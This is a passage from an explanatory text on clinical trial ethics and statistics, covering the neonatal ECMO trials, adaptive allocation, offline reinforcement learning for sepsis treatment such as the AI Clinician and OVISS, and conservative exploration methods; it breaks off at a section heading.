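ECMO spread quickly in the United States but much more slowly elsewhere. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, attribute the slower uptake to the poor quality of the first two American trials and to concerns about cost. British doctors also worried that babies saved by ECMO might live with severe disabilities. The five British ECMO centres agreed to offer the treatment to newborns only in a trial.

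Between 1993 and 1995, 55 hospitals enrolled 185 babies. Half went to a specialist centre where doctors could use ECMO, and the other half stayed where they were and continued conventional care. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reports that 30 of the 93 babies in the ECMO group died, compared with 54 of the 92 in the conventional group. The trial's steering committee stopped recruitment early because ECMO's advantage was clear.

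| Trial | How babies were divided | Deaths with conventional care | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Urn, then ECMO for the last two | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989, first stage | Equally, until the fourth death | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, 1989, second stage | All to ECMO | none treated | 1 of 20 |
| UK, 1996 | Equally | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

ECMO was better, but by less than the first trials suggested. In the British trial, 32% of the babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with one of the 40 babies on ECMO in the two American trials. Part of the difference is that the British figure includes babies who were sent for ECMO but never received it (16% of the group) and many more babies with a hole in the diaphragm, most of whom died whatever the treatment.

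Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, combined these trials with another small American one. They estimate that treating three babies with ECMO prevents one death, and that estimate comes overwhelmingly from the British data. The large conventional group also made it possible to compare disability among survivors. At the age of four, half of the 60 children assessed from the ECMO group had some disability, compared with 22 of the 35 from the conventional group. ECMO had therefore saved lives without raising the rate of disability among survivors.

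If the 92 British babies on conventional care had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 30 would have died instead of 54. The Michigan team's limited exploration ten years earlier does not fully account for these 24 additional deaths. Putting three or four babies on conventional care would have made their trial more informative, and might have shown sooner that the historical death rate was too high, but it could not have established whether ECMO was better. A trial needs about 50 babies per treatment to have 80% power to detect the difference later found in Britain. Michigan enrolled 12 babies in 18 months, so it would have needed more than 12 years. Only a trial across many hospitals could have provided the answer quickly, so using a single hospital was as much a weakness of the Michigan trial as favouring ECMO.

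### When is it still fair to draw lots?

Doctors commonly justify a randomised trial by *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. The Boston doctors stopped randomising when the difference was not quite statistically significant. If the treatments were equally good, a result at least this favourable to ECMO would occur by chance about 5.4% of the time. Some colleagues thought they should have continued randomising, since the babies in the second stage had no comparison group.

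Ware defends the decision with a calculation that assumes ECMO was equally likely, before the trial, to be worse than conventional care, just as good, or better. After the first 19 babies, the probability that it was worse falls to 1%, and the probability that it was better rises to 89%. If the calculation starts from the historical death rate instead, the probability that ECMO was better exceeds 99%. Given these figures, Ware finds it hard to justify giving the next baby an even chance of conventional care, regardless of the usual threshold for significance.

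Ware cites Benjamin Freedman's less personal version of equipoise, which allows a trial to continue as long as the medical community is divided, even if the doctors treating the patients have made up their minds. By that standard, both the Boston and British trials were justified because experts did disagree, though this may not reassure the parents of the next baby.

Berry thought it unethical for the Boston doctors to give any baby conventional care for the sake of the trial, because the earlier evidence for ECMO already outweighed anything the trial could add. The British result supports Berry's view that ECMO was the better treatment. However, Berry relied on historical death rates, and far more babies survived on conventional care in Boston than those rates predicted. Berry replied that the Michigan babies had generally been sicker. That may well be true, but it also shows how hard it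 is to compare patients from different hospitals and years without randomisation.

Even with the odds shifting gradually, the tenth baby in Michigan still had a one-in-eleven chance of getting the treatment that nearly everyone involved believed to be worse. Ware considers a sudden switch better than a long period in which an occasional patient is assigned the apparently worse treatment. Some statisticians go further and argue that evidence strong enough to change the odds is strong enough to stop the trial.

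Consent was also a difficulty in both American trials. Doctors asked parents for permission only after a baby had been randomly assigned to ECMO, and did not tell the other parents that their babies had been randomized. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught parents a choice for which they might later blame themselves. Ware believes this approach was justified but admits that withholding the information raises difficult questions.

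### Patients inside and outside the trial

A trial's power depends mostly on its smaller group. For two drugs with success rates p₁ and p₂, given to n₁ and n₂ patients, the standard error of the measured difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If n₁ is small, the first term is large, and adding patients on the other drug barely helps. The table shows how much this matters for the heart failure clinic's drugs, which work in 50% and 65% of patients. It assumes a fixed split and the usual 5% significance threshold.

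| Share of patients on the better drug | Successes among 340 patients | Power with 340 patients | Patients needed for 80% power | Of these, patients on the worse drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196 | 81% | 333 | 167 |
| 75% | 208 | 68% | 455 | 114 |
| 90% | 216 | 38% | 960 | 96 |

In a trial of 340 patients, giving 90% of them the better drug adds 20 successes compared with an equal split, but cuts the statistical power by more than half. Restoring the power takes nearly three times as many patients. Fewer patients still receive the worse drug in this larger trial than in the equally split one, which seems to favor the uneven split.

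If everybody with the disease is in the trial, adaptive allocation reduces the number of patients who get the worse drug. But suppose that for each patient in the trial, another patient elsewhere gets the worse drug while doctors wait for the result. With an equal split, 500 patients in total receive the worse drug. With a 90% split in favour of the better drug, 1,056 do. Adaptive allocation can therefore harm patients outside the trial, and whether it does more good than harm depends on how many of them there are and what treatment they get in the meantime. For a very rare disease, most patients may be in the trial.

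Investigators in real adaptive trials do not know in advance which drug is better, so they move toward such a split gradually. This also means that if general care improves during the trial, the treatment that more of the later patients receive will look better than it is.

Methods for balancing the two groups of patients range from a greedy rule to Neyman allocation, which aims only for power and gives more patients to the treatment with the more variable results. In the example above, Neyman allocation would put about 51% of the patients on the worse drug. According to *Implementing response-adaptive designs when responses are missing* (Tackney and Villar, 2025), the adaptive method that trials use most often is Bayesian response-adaptive randomisation, which is essentially Thompson sampling.

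### What regulators ask for

Drug regulators from several regions have drafted common, non-binding rules for trials that change as results come in. The International Council for Harmonisation released the draft for comment in June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration published it as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It covers changes to how participants are allocated, the sample size, the patient population and the treatments, as well as early stopping.

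The draft requires researchers to give a "clear and compelling justification" for every such design and to compare it with alternatives, including ordinary trials. They must set the rules for any change before the trial begins. They usually need special statistical methods too, because conventional ones tend to produce too many false positives and biased estimates. In one of the draft's examples, adjusting the sample size based on the results so far can more than double a trial's false-positive rate.

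The draft also notes ethical advantages, but its example is a trial that stops early once the evidence is convincing, as the British one did. Its warning that some adaptive trials provide less information about safety applies well to the Michigan trial. In comments on the draft, the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge argued that every part of a trial's design must put the welfare of patients first, including both participants and future patients.

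### When patients do not report back

The Michigan statisticians knew each baby's outcome before the next baby arrived. Trials of health apps rarely have such complete data, because participants lose interest and stop answering. Researchers running an adaptive trial have to decide how to treat a missing answer before they can assign the next person, whereas in an ordinary trial they can deal with the gaps at the end.

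Suppose 100 people try each of two apps for quitting smoking. With the first app, 20 people quit, and half of the 80 who still smoke don't reply. With the second, 25 people quit and everyone replies. A program that ignores missing answers calculates success rates of 33% and 25%, so it sends more people to the first app, even though it is worse.

Tackney and Villar studied this problem in simulations based on a real trial of two such apps with 2,415 participants, in which 14% of the answers were missing for one app and 11% for the other. They compared ignoring the missing answers with several ways of filling them in. A program can count each missing answer as a success or failure at random, using the app's estimated success rate, and revise these guesses as the estimate changes. It can also give every missing answer the same value, such as counting everyone who does not reply as a smoker.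 That would correct the error in the example, but it would penalise an app whose successful users stop opening it.

The choice of method affected how much the simulated trials explored, especially when one app had far more missing answers than the other, and could bias the final estimates of how well the apps worked. Tackney and Villar therefore also considered limiting imbalance under rules that assign treatment without randomization. Once more than 90% of participants have received one treatment, the next person gets the other. Ten of the first eleven Michigan babies received ECMO, so the same limit would have assigned the twelfth to conventional care.

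## Sepsis in intensive care: learning from records because experiments are ruled out

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs. It affects about 250,000 people a year in the UK, of whom 48,000 die, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the online registration of a planned study. Unlike the babies in the newborn trials, whose treatment was chosen only once, a patient with sepsis needs a new treatment decision every few hours, and each decision changes the patient's condition before the next.

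As sepsis worsens, the blood vessels widen, blood pressure falls and the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors can give fluids through a drip to fill the vessels, or *vasopressors*, drugs that constrict them. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage the organs, and too high a dose of vasopressor is also harmful. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) point out that practice varies enormously between doctors and that the best strategy remains uncertain.

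Such uncertainty would normally be a reason to explore, but exploring at random would endanger patients. A program that chose at random every four hours among five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor, including none, would withhold vasopressors in one decision out of five, even from a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing. It would also learn little from each patient, because what matters is survival weeks later, after a dozen or more other decisions. Thirteen decisions allow 25¹³ possible sequences, which is more than a billion billion. Jeter, Josef and colleagues call learning by trial and error on real patients "patently unethical" in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

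Doctors do run ordinary randomised trials in sepsis. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes one, VASST, in 778 patients with septic shock, the stage at which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Patients received norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure, either alone or with vasopressin. Researchers in such a trial choose two treatments beforehand and have reason to think both acceptable, whereas a program that learns freely has to try treatments that nobody has vetted for the patient.

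### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues therefore trained their program, the AI Clinician, entirely on records. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and kept 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units for the final test. They prepared the data as follows:

1. They cut each record into four-hour periods, covering up to 72 hours, and collected 48 facts about the patient for each period, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
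2. A clustering algorithm sorted the periods into 750 groups in which patients were in a similar condition. Each group is a state.
3. They divided fluid doses into five levels, starting with none, and did the same for vasopressors. This gives 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and converted the counts into probabilities.
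5. They awarded 100 points at the end if the patient survived and deducted 100 if the patient died.

The program then did its trial and error inside this table of probabilities. If the policy chooses action a in state s, the value of that state is

V(s) = Σ T(s′, s, a) · [ R(s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. T is the probability of moving there, R is the number of points received on arrival, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor of 0.99 per period, which makes later points count slightly less. In a procedure called *policy iteration*, the program started with a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, and switched each state to the action with the highest value. It repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing.

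Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions from different random samples of the Boston data and kept the one with the best worst-case estimate on the remaining patients. On the second database, that version scored 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%.

The scores are easier to judge as death rates. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough conversion, which simplifies to

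score ≈ γᵀ · 100 · (1 − 2m)

where T is the average number of periods per patient and m is the share of patients who die. The Boston records averaged 14.4 periods. If the second database was similar, the doctors' score of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in hospital. The AI Clinician's score corresponds to about 1%. Komorowski and colleagues themselves write that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed. Better dosing of two familiar drugs is very unlikely to save nearly everybody, so much of the difference probably comes from the way the policy was scored.

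### Why rare treatments look good

The records of the 13,666 patients used to build the model contain roughly 200,000 four-hour decisions, an average of about ten for each combination of the 750 states and 25 actions. But in most states doctors use a few actions repeatedly and hardly ever use the others, so the records cover only those few well.

Suppose that every treatment saves 80% of patients in a certain state, and that ten rare treatments have only five patients each on record. The chance that all five patients survive is 33% for each rare treatment, and the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 98%. A program that picks the treatment with the highest recorded survival rate will therefore nearly always pick a rare one, even though it is no better than the others.

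A program that learns online would detect such an overestimate by using the treatment, as with the overrated nurse calls. When a program learns only from records, the overestimate stays in its final policy and affects treatment from the first real patient onward.

Gottesman and colleagues saw a dangerous case of this when they trained a standard algorithm on sepsis records. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because there were hardly any records of similar patients left untreated, the algorithm had little data on how they would fare, and it rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment.

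Their policies were also unstable. Using the same patients and learning algorithm throughout, the researchers sorted the patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated both steps with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

The AI Clinician's developers removed transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which gave some protection against rare actions. Defending their work in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, almost a third, doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time.

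### Reasons that are missing from the records

More data would improve coverage, but it would not show why doctors chose as they did. For example, 200 patients might have identical recorded measurements, but the doctor can see at the bedside that 100 of them are getting worse. The doctor gives a high dose to 80 of these and to 20 of the others. If the high dose cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in the patients who look worse, and from 10% to 5% in the rest, then 33 of the 100 patients on the high dose would die, compared with 18 of the 100 on the low dose. The high dose would look almost twice as deadly in the records, even though it helps both groups.

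This is *confounding*, where the analysis leaves out something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Researchers can adjust for recorded factors but cannot test statistically whether the records omit others that matter, so Gottesman and colleagues advise asking clinicians what guides their decisions. A review of sepsis software, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, calls the assumption that nothing important is missing "rarely true".

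In end-of-life care, doctors stop vasopressors after they and the family decide that further treatment is futile, and the patient dies. A program that sees only the doses may learn to stop treatment in very sick patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) investigates this fault. Komorowski and colleagues tried to prevent it by excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer on them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours. This sensible rule removes only people who died, so it also removes patients who died because a doctor stopped the drug too early, which makes stopping early look safer than it is.

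### How 4,000 patients become seven

Before trying a learned policy on patients, researchers want to know how well it would do. The usual form of off-policy evaluation is *importance weighting*, also called importance sampling. It looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and gives them extra weight to stand in for everyone else. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

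(probability that the new policy chooses the action the patient received) / (probability that doctors choose it)

If doctors choose an action in half of such cases and the new policy always chooses it, each patient who received it gets a weight of two. If the new policy would never have chosen the action a patient received, that patient's weight is zero. The estimated value of the policy is the average of weight times outcome across all patients. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which introduces some bias but makes the estimate much steadier.

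One disagreement is enough to exclude a patient, so long treatments cause trouble. Imagine 4,000 patients with 13 decisions each, and a policy that recommends exactly one action in every state:

| Doctors' agreement with the policy at each decision | Share of patients with full agreement | Patients left out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 1,017 |
| 80% | 5.5% | 220 |
| 70% | 1.0% | 39 |
| 50% | 0.01% | fewer than one |

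With 70% agreement, 39 patients remain, each with a weight of about 103. If eight of them died, the estimated death rate would be 21%, but the true rate could easily be from about 10% to 36%. That range includes death rates far below and far above that of ordinary care.

The weights are rarely equal, which makes matters worse. Suppose that for one of the 39 patients, two of the 13 decisions were ones that doctors make only 15% of the time. That patient's weight is about 2,250, or 36% of the total. Statisticians summarise this with the *effective sample size*:

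(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same, and here it is seven. One patient's survival or death largely determines whether the policy appears to save lives.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice left only 167. The 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because short stays give the policy and the doctors fewer chances to disagree. The evaluation of a policy for long, complicated illness therefore relied on patients who left intensive care, alive or dead, after about 15 hours on average.

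The method can even make a harmful policy look good. A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors matches only the records of patients who received neither, and most of those patients were not very ill. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, this policy appeared to do better than all the others, including the doctors' policy.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep more patients in the calculation by assuming that the AI Clinician would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose one of the other 24 actions in the remaining 1%. This gives every patient a weight above zero. But if doctors choose two actions equally often, a patient who received the recommended one still gets nearly 2,400 times the weight of a patient who received the other, so the patients who would otherwise have been excluded hardly affect the result.

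### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The no-treatment policy also did well in the AI Clinician's own results, outscoring the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that the scoring was flawed. They argued that a policy can score well by agreeing with doctors about easy patients and disagreeing about difficult ones, because the difficult patients' deaths then barely lower its score.

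Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the no-treatment score reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias favoured their program, the AI Clinician. They argued that if it did, the program would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician was not simply copying the no-treatment policy, but it does not answer the wider objection. Difficult patients can drop out of a policy's score just as easily when it recommends more treatment than they received as when it recommends less.

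Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the program and showed its advice for one patient. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's average blood pressure was below the recommended 65 millimetres of mercury, yet the program advised no treatment. This is weak evidence against the original program. The rebuilt version used data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both kinds of drug, and worked with one-hour periods. Komorowski and colleagues objected to drawing conclusions from a single unusual case, since the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

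The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues thought the program should earn a reward for restoring blood pressure, because otherwise it could not learn what vasopressors are for. Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened survival. Both have a point, since a program rewarded only for survival gets feedback too late to learn much from it, while rewarding blood pressure may teach it to choose treatments that raise blood pressure without helping patients survive.

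The AI Clinician's developers also offered as evidence a graph showing that the fewest patients died when their doctors happened to give the recommended doses, and that deaths rose as the doses moved further away in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy of their own, one that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anybody. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Very sick patients receive very high doses and often die, while nearly all the doses these policies recommend are low by comparison. A large gap between the actual and recommended dose is therefore mainly a sign that the patient was very sick.

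In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. A new policy could save lives only where it differs from the doctors, but Komorowski and colleagues agreed that little can be inferred about either in those cases.

### What happens within four hours

Vasopressors act almost immediately, so blood pressure can change a lot within one of the AI Clinician's four-hour periods. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor quickly starts a high dose, giving hourly readings of 75, 50, 65 and 78. The average is 67, which is above the target, so the record shows a patient with acceptable pressure receiving a high dose. Jeter and colleagues warn that a program could learn to give high doses to patients whose pressure is acceptable.

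The example also mixes up cause and effect. The state is meant to describe the patient before the decision, but here it includes readings that the drug had already improved. At the bedside, the program would have to choose a dose without those readings. Similarly, the AI Clinician could use laboratory results before anybody could have seen them, because the database listed each result under the time doctors took the sample.

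Shorter periods reduce the problem. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared periods of one, two, four and eight hours in otherwise identical sepsis experiments, and policies based on one or two hours did best overall. But this comparison also relied on records, and cutting each period from four hours to one turns 13 decisions into 52, which leaves even fewer patients whose doctors agreed with the policy throughout.

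Clinicians do not make decisions at fixed intervals. A nurse may adjust a drip three times in an hour and then leave it alone all night. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found in a simulated trial that programs trained on data divided into regular periods adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. Standard evaluation on records could not detect this weakness if researchers had divided the test data into the same regular periods, so a program could pass every retrospective check and enter a clinical trial with the fault uncorrected.

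### When to start a second drug

In a later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) considered only whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. Their program made this decision every hour for up to 120 hours. Choosing between two options an hour requires far less data than choosing among 25, though there are more decisions to make.

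Kalimouttou and colleagues developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients in the test, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors acted as the rule recommended.

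Vasopressin may not have caused the difference, because the records did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors got it under control. A team that recognises shock early may give both vasopressin and antibiotics early, and the patient may survive because of the antibiotics. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole result if it were linked to both the treatment and the outcome by a factor of 1.46. The speed of treating an infection could plausibly have that much influence.

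The finding also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour periods, or when every part of the reward had the same weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the estimated reduction in the odds of death shrank to 9%, and the data were compatible with no benefit.

The reward may have favoured vasopressin. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the program lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so the points from repeated reductions could outweigh the penalty for a death. Randomised trials have shown that vasopressin allows doctors to use less norepinephrine, but not that it reduces deaths overall. A program trained with this reward could therefore learn to recommend vasopressin even if the drug prevented no deaths.

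Murray and colleagues also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, such as waiting until the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7. Guidelines already suggest adding vasopressin at around 0.25 to 0.5, so beating a rule that waits longer proves little. The estimated benefit is also larger than the randomised evidence suggests. In trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative reduction in deaths was about 5%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

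Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor, said in CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do, but does show that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts earlier. She is right about the first point, but on the second, the records show only an association between earlier vasopressin and better outcomes. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

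The study did give researchers a specific question to test. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial that randomly assigns whole hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4. Both thresholds lie within usual practice, and doctors may depart from them when a patient needs something else. Doctors accept this kind of exploration in septic shock because patients in either group receive care that many good hospitals would have given anyway.

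### Staying close to what doctors have done

Because errors in records make rare treatments look better than they are, many offline methods are deliberately *pessimistic*. They either give an action a lower estimated value the less data there is on it, or exclude actions that rarely appear in the data.

Suppose 800 patients in the same condition received treatment A and 79% survived, while five received treatment B and all survived. An ordinary program would choose B. A pessimistic program might compare the lowest survival rates reasonably compatible with the data. With a 5% chance of error, those are 77% for A and 55% for B, so the program chooses A. B would overtake A if it had been given to 12 patients and all had survived.

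But nobody will treat the other seven patients. Even if B saves 90% of patients, the program will keep recommending A. As Gottesman and colleagues put it, "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". They think the realistic aim is to identify the best of the decisions doctors already make. In a later comment, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), they conclude that learning from records is more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

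Staying close to past practice can also preserve its mistakes. If most doctors give too much fluid, a program that must stay close to what they do will give too much as well. Yan and colleagues therefore combine two restrictions in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. One keeps the policy where there are enough data, and the other uses medical knowledge to rule out physiologically dangerous states, even if doctors' choices sometimes led there. They prove that the resulting policy comes close to the best one that the data support, though that may be much worse than the best possible policy.

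On the Boston records, Yan and colleagues estimate that their policy would reduce deaths by 78% compared with the doctors. Pessimism protects against errors from small samples, but not against confounding. If thousands of patients received a treatment for reasons that nobody wrote down, the estimated effect of that treatment will be precise but wrong. The size of the claimed benefit is a reason for doubt, as it was with the AI Clinician.

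### From records to the bedside

Researchers can let a program explore within limits on simulated sepsis patients, but eventually someone has to test it in a real hospital. The AI Clinician's developers have approached this in stages, starting with *shadow mode*, in which off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed its recommendations for batches of anonymised patient data. No patient's treatment changed, so this stage could expose absurd advice but could not show whether advice that seemed sensible would work.

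In the next stage, the program is to run in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. Senior doctors will record whether each suggested dose seems appropriate, whether they will change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The study is meant to show that the system works on a busy ward and to prepare for a large randomised trial. In May 2026, MedPath still listed the bedside study as not yet recruiting, more than seven years after the original paper.

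Letting doctors veto the program's recommendations makes its first use much safer, but it also limits what anyone can learn. If doctors follow the program only where they already agree with it, the new data will cover the same treatments as the old. The recommendations they reject, which might be the program's best or its worst, remain untested. A randomised trial can still measure whether patients do better when their doctors have access to the program, but it won't show whether the rejected advice was any good.

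### Insulin: a learned policy reaches patients

Work on insulin dosing for people with type 2 diabetes has progressed faster. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) presents a program called RL-DITR, which learned by trying doses on a computer model of patients. Its developers first tested it in simulation. They then had reviewers compare its doses for hospital patients with those of junior and mid-level doctors, without knowing which doses came from the program. After both tests, the developers used it under supervision in a trial with 16 patients.

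Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre during the trial. No patient had a severe episode of low blood glucose, or of high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Because everyone received the program's doses, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the program, and regular hospital meals and closer attention may also lower glucose. The safety result is encouraging, but the trial had only 16 patients. Even if one patient in six were prone to a severe episode under the program, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 would have one.

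Such a trial is easier to justify in diabetes than in sepsis. Staff can measure glucose several times a day, so the program soon gets a result for each dose instead of waiting weeks for data on survival. If a dose is slightly too high, a nurse can usually correct it with sugar and the program can reduce the next one. Doctors can also recognise a dangerous insulin dose before giving it, whereas in sepsis they often disagree about which doses are dangerous.

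## Simulated sepsis and HIV treatment: capping how far any patient may fall below standard care

*Conservative exploration* lets a program try treatments that are too rare in the records to evaluate, as long as the results do not fall too far below those of a baseline policy. Researchers have tested the idea on simulated patients with sepsis and HIV.

### Earning credit before spending it

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, start from a company that wants to try out new versions of its website but can never afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue. Applied to patients, their condition is

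μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

for every number of patients t. Here μ(1) is the true success rate of the treatment that the first patient gets, and so on. The success rate of standard treatment is μ₀, and α (alpha) is the share of its successes that the clinic is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the program's credit, which must never fall below zero.

Suppose the standard treatment, drug A, works in 50% of the heart failure patients, and the clinic accepts a loss of 10%. The clinic then needs an average of 0.45 successes per patient, so each patient on drug A adds 0.05 to the credit. The program has no data on a new drug and has to allow for the chance that the drug might never work, in which case one patient on it would use up 0.45. So nine patients must get drug A before the tenth can try the new drug, which brings the credit back to zero.

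As results come in, the program replaces this worst case with the lowest success rate reasonably compatible with the data. If the new drug works in 20 of its first 30 patients, that rate is about 50%, allowing a 5% chance of error. Giving the new drug then earns as much credit as giving drug A. In practice, reaching this point takes more patients, because a program that checks the results after every patient needs a wider safety margin.

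Wu and colleagues' algorithm picks the treatment with the highest upper confidence bound, but gives the standard treatment instead if the credit might not stay above zero under cautious assumptions. The extra regret is roughly proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of new treatments, so halving the accepted loss α doubles the extra regret. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A simpler rule, which gives only the standard treatment until it has built up enough credit to cover any later losses, has far more regret.

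### Why a good average does not protect a patient

A hospital cannot make up for one patient's death by saving the next, as a company can make up for a lost sale. Suppose standard care saves 80% of sepsis patients and the hospital accepts a relative loss of 5%, so the required average is 76%. Each patient on standard care then adds 0.04 to the program's credit, which is the number of expected survivors above the requirement. After 19 such patients the credit is 0.76, and the program may give the twentieth a treatment that is certain to be fatal. After 1,900, it may do this to 100 patients in a row.

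A program that explores may choose a fatal treatment because it lacks the data to predict the outcome. The earlier algorithms that Xu and colleagues criticise build up an allowance for exploration over previous patients, then explore freely throughout one patient's treatment.

The credit is also harder to calculate when a treatment involves several decisions. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild credit immediately. For example, if an experimental dose has left a patient with fluid in the lungs, standard care will do worse than usual for a while.

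### A separate budget for each patient

Xu and colleagues therefore give each patient an exploration budget, η (eta), and require that at every point in the treatment

Σ max{ V(s) − Q(s, a), 0 } ≤ η

The sum runs over the decisions made so far for that patient. V(s) is the expected total reward if the baseline policy makes all the remaining decisions. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the program chooses action a now and leaves the rest to the baseline. The difference is the expected reward the patient loses through this one choice. The condition must hold for all patients simultaneously with high probability, such as 95%.

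Suppose the budget is six percentage points of survival. The program's first choice lowers a patient's chance of survival by two points. The second raises it by three, but the deficit stays at two because gains do not cancel losses. The third lowers it by another two, which brings the deficit to four. That is more than half the budget, so the baseline policy takes over for the rest of the treatment. The program stops at half because the next choice might lower the patient's chance of survival by as much as three points.

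Until then, the program follows an optimistic policy, which adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated value, as an upper confidence bound rule does. The baseline policy subtracts a similar amount, so it favors treatments already shown to work. The program recalculates the baseline after every patient. Once the data show that a new treatment works well, later patients must get that treatment or one that is only slightly worse.

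The program does not know the true V and Q, so it compares an optimistic estimate for the baseline with a pessimistic one for the chosen action. Uncertainty therefore uses up the budget even if the action does no harm. The allowance for one decision is

4H · √(S · L / n)

where H is the number of decisions per patient, S the number of states, and n the number of times the data contain that action in that state. L is a logarithm, about 28 in the sepsis simulation if the permitted chance of failure is 5%. With 20 decisions, 750 states and 100 earlier uses of the action, the allowance is nearly 1,200, although no patient's total reward can exceed 20. Taken literally, the formula would hand every patient over to the baseline after one exploratory decision, so the simulations presumably used a much smaller allowance.

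### Exploring the later days of an illness

A program that always started exploring on admission would often use up its budget within a few decisions, so it would learn a lot about the first day of sepsis and hardly anything about the third.

Xu and colleagues solve this by spreading one course of exploration over several patients. When the baseline policy takes over, the program records the patient's state. It treats the next patient with the baseline until that patient reaches the same state, then resumes exploring. A patient who never reaches that state gets the baseline throughout. The program continues until it has made as many exploratory decisions as a complete treatment contains. Together, these partial explorations are statistically equivalent to one patient whom the optimistic policy treated from beginning to end.

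### 50,000 simulated patients with sepsis

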